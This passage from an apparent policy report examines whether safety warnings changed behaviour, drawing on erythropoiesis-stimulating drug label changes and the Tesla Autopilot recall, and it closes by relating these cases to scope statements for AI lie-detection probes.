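| Cancer care, Medicare | Yes, but with a payment limit from July 2007 | No | Fell sharply |
| Cancer care, VHA | No | No | Continued to fall, with an extra drop |

The VHA row comes from Hoque and colleagues, who studied veterans on chemotherapy. VHA doctors receive a fixed salary and earn nothing extra for giving an expensive drug. Between 2005 and 2012, the share of patients on one ESA fell from 22 to 1 percent, and the share on another fell from 11 to 1 percent. The decline began before the boxed warning, probably because doctors were reacting to the trials, and the warning coincided with further drops of about 4 and 3 percentage points. Doctors evidently didn't need a payment cut to prescribe less of these drugs. Financial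 incentives may have slowed the change among doctors elsewhere.

The dialysis data offer some support for this idea. Nonprofit clinics cut their average weekly dose by 2,487 units after the warning, while for-profit clinics made no significant change. But Thamer and colleagues didn't test whether the difference between the two groups' responses was larger than chance would explain, and the changes at individual companies didn't consistently follow profit status. One large for-profit chain cut its dose by 2,148 units, another barely changed, and the largest nonprofit chain raised its dose, though from a low level. Each company set its own treatment protocols, which may have mattered as much as who owned the clinic.

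In January 2011 Medicare began paying dialysis clinics a fixed amount that included the drugs, so extra doses became a cost instead of a source of income. Thamer and colleagues cite the manufacturer's report that the new system caused sales of its main dialysis ESA to fall 27 percent in the third quarter of that year. But the FDA had announced new dosing advice for kidney patients in June 2011, which may also have reduced sales.

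In cancer care, the effects of the 2007 warning also can't be separated from those of the Medicare payment limit, because the two came only four months apart. Hoque and colleagues describe a study, which included a control group, that attributed a fall of about 20 percentage points in the likelihood of ESA use to the two together. The payment limit probably caused much of the fall, but its cutoff was based on the safety concerns behind the warning.

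The signed form was introduced when few patients were still getting the drugs, so it could not have reduced their use by much, and these results do not show that such a form is useless. In the VHA, patients who started an ESA after 2010 had more severe anemia than those who started earlier, which could mean that the form made doctors or patients more reluctant to use the drugs. But by then, the patients starting an ESA were a very small and unusual group.

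Rates of blood clots and deaths among chemotherapy patients in the VHA did not fall as use of the drugs declined. The study may not have been able to detect an improvement, because so few patients were still on the drugs in the later years.

### The Tesla Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse." The fix was a software update. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), nearly 99 percent of the cars had it by January 2026, so it probably reached a larger share of its intended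 audience than most paper warnings do.

The update made alerts larger and moved them higher on the screen in two models. It also monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on and required more attention near traffic controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the alerts would lose Autopilot for a week. This suspension resembles the hard stop in the warfarin trial, but it takes effect only after several failures.

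NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy within five months. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In six, it lost control on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while cruise control kept running.

The update added a way to turn on Autopilot that was meant to prevent this last kind of confusion. When Autopilot is turned on this way, a driver who overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably. But Tesla left the feature off by default in cars already on the road, and owners could turn it on or off in a menu, even while driving. Drivers who are confused about Autopilot's modes may be especially unlikely to look for that setting.

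NHTSA also tested updated cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began. The test doesn't show how the cars behave with a working camera, but covering the camera is an obvious step for a driver who dislikes the alerts.

Twenty crashes don't show that the recall failed, because nobody can tell whether crashes became more or less common without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update and for counts of the warnings drivers received, which is roughly the data an interrupted time series would need. Other changes would still complicate the analysis. Tesla had separately released updates to reduce crashes from hydroplaning and in high-speed turn lanes, and it later altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring. In the notice that opened the inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*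 (2024), NHTSA asks why the recall left out the separate updates.

The regulator has since also investigated Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. In March 2026 it upgraded an investigation covering about 3.2 million vehicles to a stage that often precedes a recall (Shepardson and Sriram, 2026). That investigation concerns a different product, so it doesn't settle whether the Autopilot update worked.

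### Which features went with a change in behavior

Drug use fell most where something besides the label affected the decision, such as Medicare refusing to pay, the VHA requiring a suicide-risk assessment, or a pharmacist being able to see that a patient had been prescribed two drugs that must not be combined. The wording of the label may have mattered less than whether anyone had to act on it before the patient got the drug. These cases also had the most publicity or the strongest new evidence, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

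The timing of a warning also seems to matter. After the montelukast warning, doctors cut back far more on starting patients on the drug than on keeping them on it. If developers behave similarly, a scope statement will help more while a team is choosing a detector than after the team already relies on it. Someone who has used a tool for a year without noticing a failure may also discount a warning about it.

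Drug warnings are simpler to follow than scope statements, however. A doctor can comply with most of them by prescribing less, and the change will show up in prescription records. A developer who reads that a probe misses spontaneous lies should usually keep running both the probe and the other checks. The nearest medical equivalent is an advisory to keep prescribing a drug but monitor patients more closely, and in the review by Dusetzina and colleagues, the extra monitoring did not last long.
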